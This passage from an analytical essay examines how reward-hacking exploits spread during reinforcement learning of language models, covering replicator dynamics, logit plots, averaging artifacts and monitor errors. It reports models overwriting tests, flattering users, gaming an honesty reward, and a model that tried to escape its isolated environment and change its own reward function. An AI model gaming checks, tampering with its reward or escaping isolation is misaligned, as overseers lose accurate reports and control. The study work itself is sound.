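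The review found problems in more than 10% of the environments. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) lists reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors among these problems, so not every faulty environment contained an exploit. Xataka also reports that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

Li and colleagues' reasoning about shared parameters suggests that faults in 10% of environments may matter little if a model tries the same exploit everywhere. Each kind of fault would account for only part of the 10%, so the exploit would fail in most environments and lose probability on average. The low share of faulty environments gives less protection against a model that first checks for a fault and otherwise solves the task normally. This habit loses little reward in environments without faults and gains reward from every kind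 of fault.

An Anthropic experiment fits this concern. The company deliberately trained a model from its Opus class on 80 real environments that had allowed reward hacking. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attack other systems and change its own reward function. ITmedia reports that neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparably dangerous behaviour. Training on the faulty environments therefore seems to have produced behaviour that went well beyond exploiting their individual faults.

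Anthropic had used a more drastic repair in February, while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to Xataka, the model had learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. It did this by adding more and more warnings and qualifications. Engineers returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing. Unlike a patch alone, a rollback restores the earlier probabilities. In the replicator example with exploits A and B, patching A without a rollback leaves B at 1%, and B takes over after 4.7 units of time. Patching A and restarting from the original model returns B to one in a million, and B then takes over after 23 units. A three-day rollback undoes only three days of growth, so its value depends on how early someone notices the exploit.

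In a later post, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Removing a faulty environment avoids the problem of an incomplete patch, since no variant of the exploit can earn reward there. But removal doesn't lower the probability of exploits the model has already learned, and these can still spread if another environment rewards them.

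## Whether a measured takeover counts as sudden

The sixth premise equates a measured hacking rate with p, the exploit's probability on one prompt in one training run. But a published curve usually combines many prompts and sometimes several runs.

### Averages over prompts

Suppose that each prompt follows the replicator equation separately, and that the exploit's initial frequency ranges from 0.1 on some prompts to 0.000001 on others, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On any one prompt, the exploit takes 4.4/s steps to go from 10% to 90%. It reaches 50% after 2.2/s steps on the prompts where it starts most common and after 13.8/s steps where it starts rarest, so the midpoints are spread over 11.6/s steps. The average over all prompts therefore takes about 10/s steps to go from 10% to 90%, more than twice as long as any single prompt, and looks gradual.

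The average exploit rate is also a poor basis for predicting the delay. It starts at 0.9%, and a single arm starting there would reach 50% after 4.7/s. The average takes 8/s because a fifth of the prompts produce about 90% of the initial exploits and the rest start at much lower rates.

Under plain softmax gradient, the average over the same prompts would reach 10% after about 40/c, 50% after 3,200/c and 90% after more than 300,000/c. The average would rise slowly even though each takeover was abrupt. Transfer between prompts prevents this by bringing their midpoints closer together.

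### Averages over runs

Suppose an exploit goes from 10% to 90% within 5 steps in each of five runs, but the takeovers happen at steps 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The mean of the five runs takes about 80 steps to cover the same range. With more runs, the separate jumps in the mean merge into a smooth rise, unlike the curve of any single run. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step with at least 50% hacking rollouts and found that it varied between identical runs.

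The mean is even less informative when some runs never hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, which it could exploit by overwriting tests, flattering medical users or inventing biographical facts. In an earlier benchmark of interventions in the coding environment, they ran each main setting with three random seeds. Without an intervention, every run hacked, usually after 80 to 100 steps. When a monitor flagged suspected hacks and training penalized or discarded them, most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

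With penalties from a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the hacking rate after training averaged 15% across three runs, one of which had hacked. If the other two were near zero, the run that hacked was near 45%, so no run was close to the average.

The rewards help explain why the outcome was so uncertain. A hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5, the same as most failed programs, if the monitor caught it. Its expected reward was 0.8, slightly more than a failure but much less than a correct solution. While hacks were rare, their average reward in practice depended on which ones the monitor missed. In the run where hacking spread, a few missed hacks around step 50 briefly lifted that average above the batch average, and by about step 100 hacks made up roughly 20% of rollouts.

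Three seeds can show that runs differ, but they are too few to estimate how often an intervention fails. If hacking takes over in half of all runs under some setting, there is still a one-in-eight chance that it takes over in none of the three.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used many more runs. They trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many network sizes, the runs split into a cluster that succeeded and a cluster that failed. As the networks grew, the most common outcome jumped from failure to success, while the mean accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The same could happen with training recipes. If a change of recipe raises the chance of a takeover from 40% to 60%, comparing one run of each recipe may seem to reveal a threshold.

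### A steady climb on a linear axis

A linear axis can make a takeover look sudden when it isn't, although averaging usually hides suddenness. In a replicator run with s = 0.1 per step and an initial frequency of 0.0001, the exploit reaches 1% at step 46, 10% at step 70, half at step 92 and 90% at step 114. On a plot ten centimetres high, the curve stays within the bottom millimetre for the first 46 steps and then seems to take off, even though the odds of the exploit grow by the same 10.5% at every step. The ratio of rise time (from 10% to 90%) to delay (the time to reach half) is 0.48, so the takeover is not especially sudden.

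A 50% threshold reinforces the impression of suddenness by reporting the whole climb as a single point in training. Different thresholds also give different onsets. Wong and colleagues' benchmark counts a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct rollouts in a training step. Since the untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, this can happen well before hacks reach half of all rollouts, so their 80 to 100 steps are not directly comparable with Deng and colleagues' onsets. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds, which at least shows how much the onset depends on the choice.

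### Plotting the logit

A better check is to plot the log-odds of hacking, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the hacking rate, against training steps, with a separate line for each prompt and each seed. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same scale for the success rate on a prompt, and derives that an idealized update changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to the gradient of the objective.

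Under the replicator equation, the plot is a straight line. Under the other two laws, it steepens until the exploit reaches half of all rollouts and then flattens. The table gives the slope at each exploit share as a fraction of the slope at one half.

| Exploit's share | Replicator | GRPO, large groups | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
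| 10% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A steepening line is therefore not enough to show that anything changed during training. Under each law, with a constant reward gap and learning rate, the slope depends only on the exploit's current share. If the growth rate really changed at some step, for example because of a patch or a new learning rate, the slope at a given share would differ before and after that step. The lines of many prompts would also bend at that step, whether the exploit's share was 2% or 30%. Transfer can bend the lines too, but then the bend on prompts where the exploit is rare should coincide with its takeover on prompts where it is common.

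Wong and colleagues' benchmark contains a likely example of a real change. In some runs, the monitor flagged more than half of the rollouts, and training discarded them. So few remained that a handful of missed hacks dominated each update, and hacking broke out within a few steps. The exploit spread faster because training had removed competing rollouts from the batch, an effect that none of the three growth laws includes.

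Averaging can make a logit plot shallower in the middle. In the example with initial frequencies from 0.1 to 0.000001, the slope of the averaged curve starts at 0.96s, falls to 0.34s in the middle and then rises again. If only an averaged curve is available, a shallower stretch between two steep ones suggests that the average mixes prompts or runs with different delays.

The main practical difficulty is that the logit is undefined when a sample contains no exploits. A common remedy is to add one half to both counts. For a prompt with 16 honest rollouts, this gives ln(0.5/16.5) = −3.5, the same as a share of 3%. The plotted logit then stays near −3.5 while the exploit's true share rises from one in a million to a few per cent. It bends upwards only when exploits begin to appear in the sample, so the bend comes entirely from the sample size. Pooling prompts with similar initial frequencies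 and drawing extra samples from saved checkpoints both help. For a rare exploit, the standard error of the logit is about 1/√k, where k is the number of exploits found. Ten exploits give an error of about 0.3, so measuring a rate of 0.1% that precisely takes about 10,000 rollouts.

### The argument about metrics

Both problems, the scale and the sample size, came up in a 2023 debate over reports that some abilities appear abruptly as language models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abruptness often comes from the metric. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the accuracy per token rises from 50% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 35%. More than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.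 When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the answers with continuous metrics, the improvement looked smooth. They also showed that small test sets can make weak models look incapable, just as 16 rollouts can make an exploit look absent.

The argument that all-or-nothing metrics make gradual change look sudden applies only partly to exploits. The probability of each token in an exploit may change smoothly while complete exploits seem to appear suddenly. But a pass/fail checker rewards only complete exploits, so counting them measures the behaviour that training reinforces. A per-token score would give a smoother curve, but it would also count partial matches to an exploit, which earn no reward.

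Later work also found jumps that continuous metrics do not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models gave to the correct choice and still found a turning point once pre-training loss had fallen far enough. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the largest loss on any token, and their runs still formed two clusters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which four successively larger models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. On the logit scale, the increases are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.6. If the models are evenly spaced in size, the last increase is a real acceleration.

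These comparisons are between models of different sizes, so they provide little evidence about how fast an exploit spreads within one run. The same is true of the phase transitions in reward hacking that Pan and colleagues reported in 2022. They varied the capability of reinforcement-learning agents through model size, action precision, observation noise and training time, and found thresholds beyond which the agents' behaviour changed and their true reward dropped sharply. A threshold between less and more capable agents does not measure how many steps an exploit needs to go from 10% to 90% of rollouts.

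### What the detector counts

Even a separate logit plot for each prompt and seed depends on what the detector counts as a hack. Wong and colleagues' benchmark limits the term to responses that pass only the tests they wrote themselves. After training without an intervention, 79% of responses did this, and another 14% overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Deng and colleagues count such a mixed response as a hack if its tests are harmful, for example because they would accept an empty solution. In some of the benchmark's runs, hacks in the strict sense replaced mixed responses late in training, so the strict hacking rate can rise even if the share of responses that overwrite the tests stays constant.

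A count can also combine an exploit with ordinary mistakes. In Deng and colleagues' second loophole, passing a few visible tests was enough for full reward. Many of the programs that passed only those tests were faulty attempts. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. As with failed test rewrites, counting both kinds together gives the wrong p0.

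Detectors also make errors, and the errors can change during a run. One of the benchmark's monitors was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, with a threshold chosen to flag 5% of honest rollouts. A hacking curve based on that probe would start near 5% even if the exploit was rare, and would bend upwards once real hacks outnumbered false alarms. Another monitor, a language-model judge, identified hacks with 67% accuracy before training but only about 50% during it. In runs where the model hacked, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy between the start and the end, in one case apparently because the responses had become too long for the judge. A detector that gets worse can make an exploit seem to level off while it is still spreading. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem in their curves by checking every program against the full set of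 tests.

### Estimating an exploit before it appears

Filling in the early part of a logit plot requires the probability of an exploit that the model almost never produces. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which draws samples from a source that produces the rare event more often and weights each sample to correct for the change of source.

In EleutherAI's version, a second model supplies the opening words of the reasoning, and the model under study continues from there. The estimate is

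exploit probability ≈ average of [E × p(opening) / q(opening)]

E is 1 if the completed answer is an exploit and 0 if not. The model under study would write the opening with probability p(opening), and the second model writes it with probability q(opening). Suppose the second model writes some opening one time in a hundred, the model under study writes it one time in a million, and half of the answers that follow are exploits. Each exploit then gets a weight of 0.0001, and this opening adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001, or one in two million, to the estimate. This equals the probability that the model under study would write the opening and then exploit the checker.

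The method works well only if the openings lead to exploits and are natural for the model under study. EleutherAI therefore trained a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out. When allowed to reason again, the copy often reasoned towards an exploit in a style close to the original's. Its five-word openings were far more probable under the original model than those from a model of another family. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also less probable than the copy's, and they led to exploits much less often.

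EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some types of exploit and tested it on others, using supervised training, not reinforcement learning. The measured rates in the table come from direct sampling, with 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
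| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by factors of 60 to about 100,000. They also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15, while the measured rate rose. On a logit plot, that would look like a steep drop followed by a steep rise. The late estimates above 100% are another sign that the weights are noisy.

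Between checkpoints 6 and 25, the measured rate rose by 0.04 percentage points per step, if the checkpoint numbers count steps. Between checkpoints 25 and 76, it rose by 0.66 points per step, about 16 times as fast. On the logit scale, however, the two slopes are 0.069 and 0.076 per step, so the plot is almost a straight line. A nearly constant logit slope is plausible for supervised training, because the examples contain exploits at every step, however rarely the model produces its own. The close match may be partly luck, though, because the rates are averages over several types of exploit.

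EleutherAI read the reasoning behind the exploits that occurred without help and found a likely reason for the low estimates. At checkpoint 15, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, only about one in six did. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that fooled the checker. Openings that steer the model towards deliberate cheating miss these accidental exploits. The method may therefore have tracked the growth of deliberate exploits, while the measured rate mostly counted accidental ones.

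EleutherAI used the trend in the estimates, which was more informative than their level, to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed 10%. With only the earliest checkpoints, types that later exceeded 10% had a steeper trend than types that didn't in 90% of comparisons, rising to 100% with slightly more data. With openings from an unrelated model, the figures were 63% and 82%, and tracking the probability of example exploits did no better than chance. But eight of the ten negative cases came from models that EleutherAI had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish two kinds of training. Predicting which exploits will spread within a single reinforcement-learning run is much harder, and EleutherAI has not yet tested the method on such a run.
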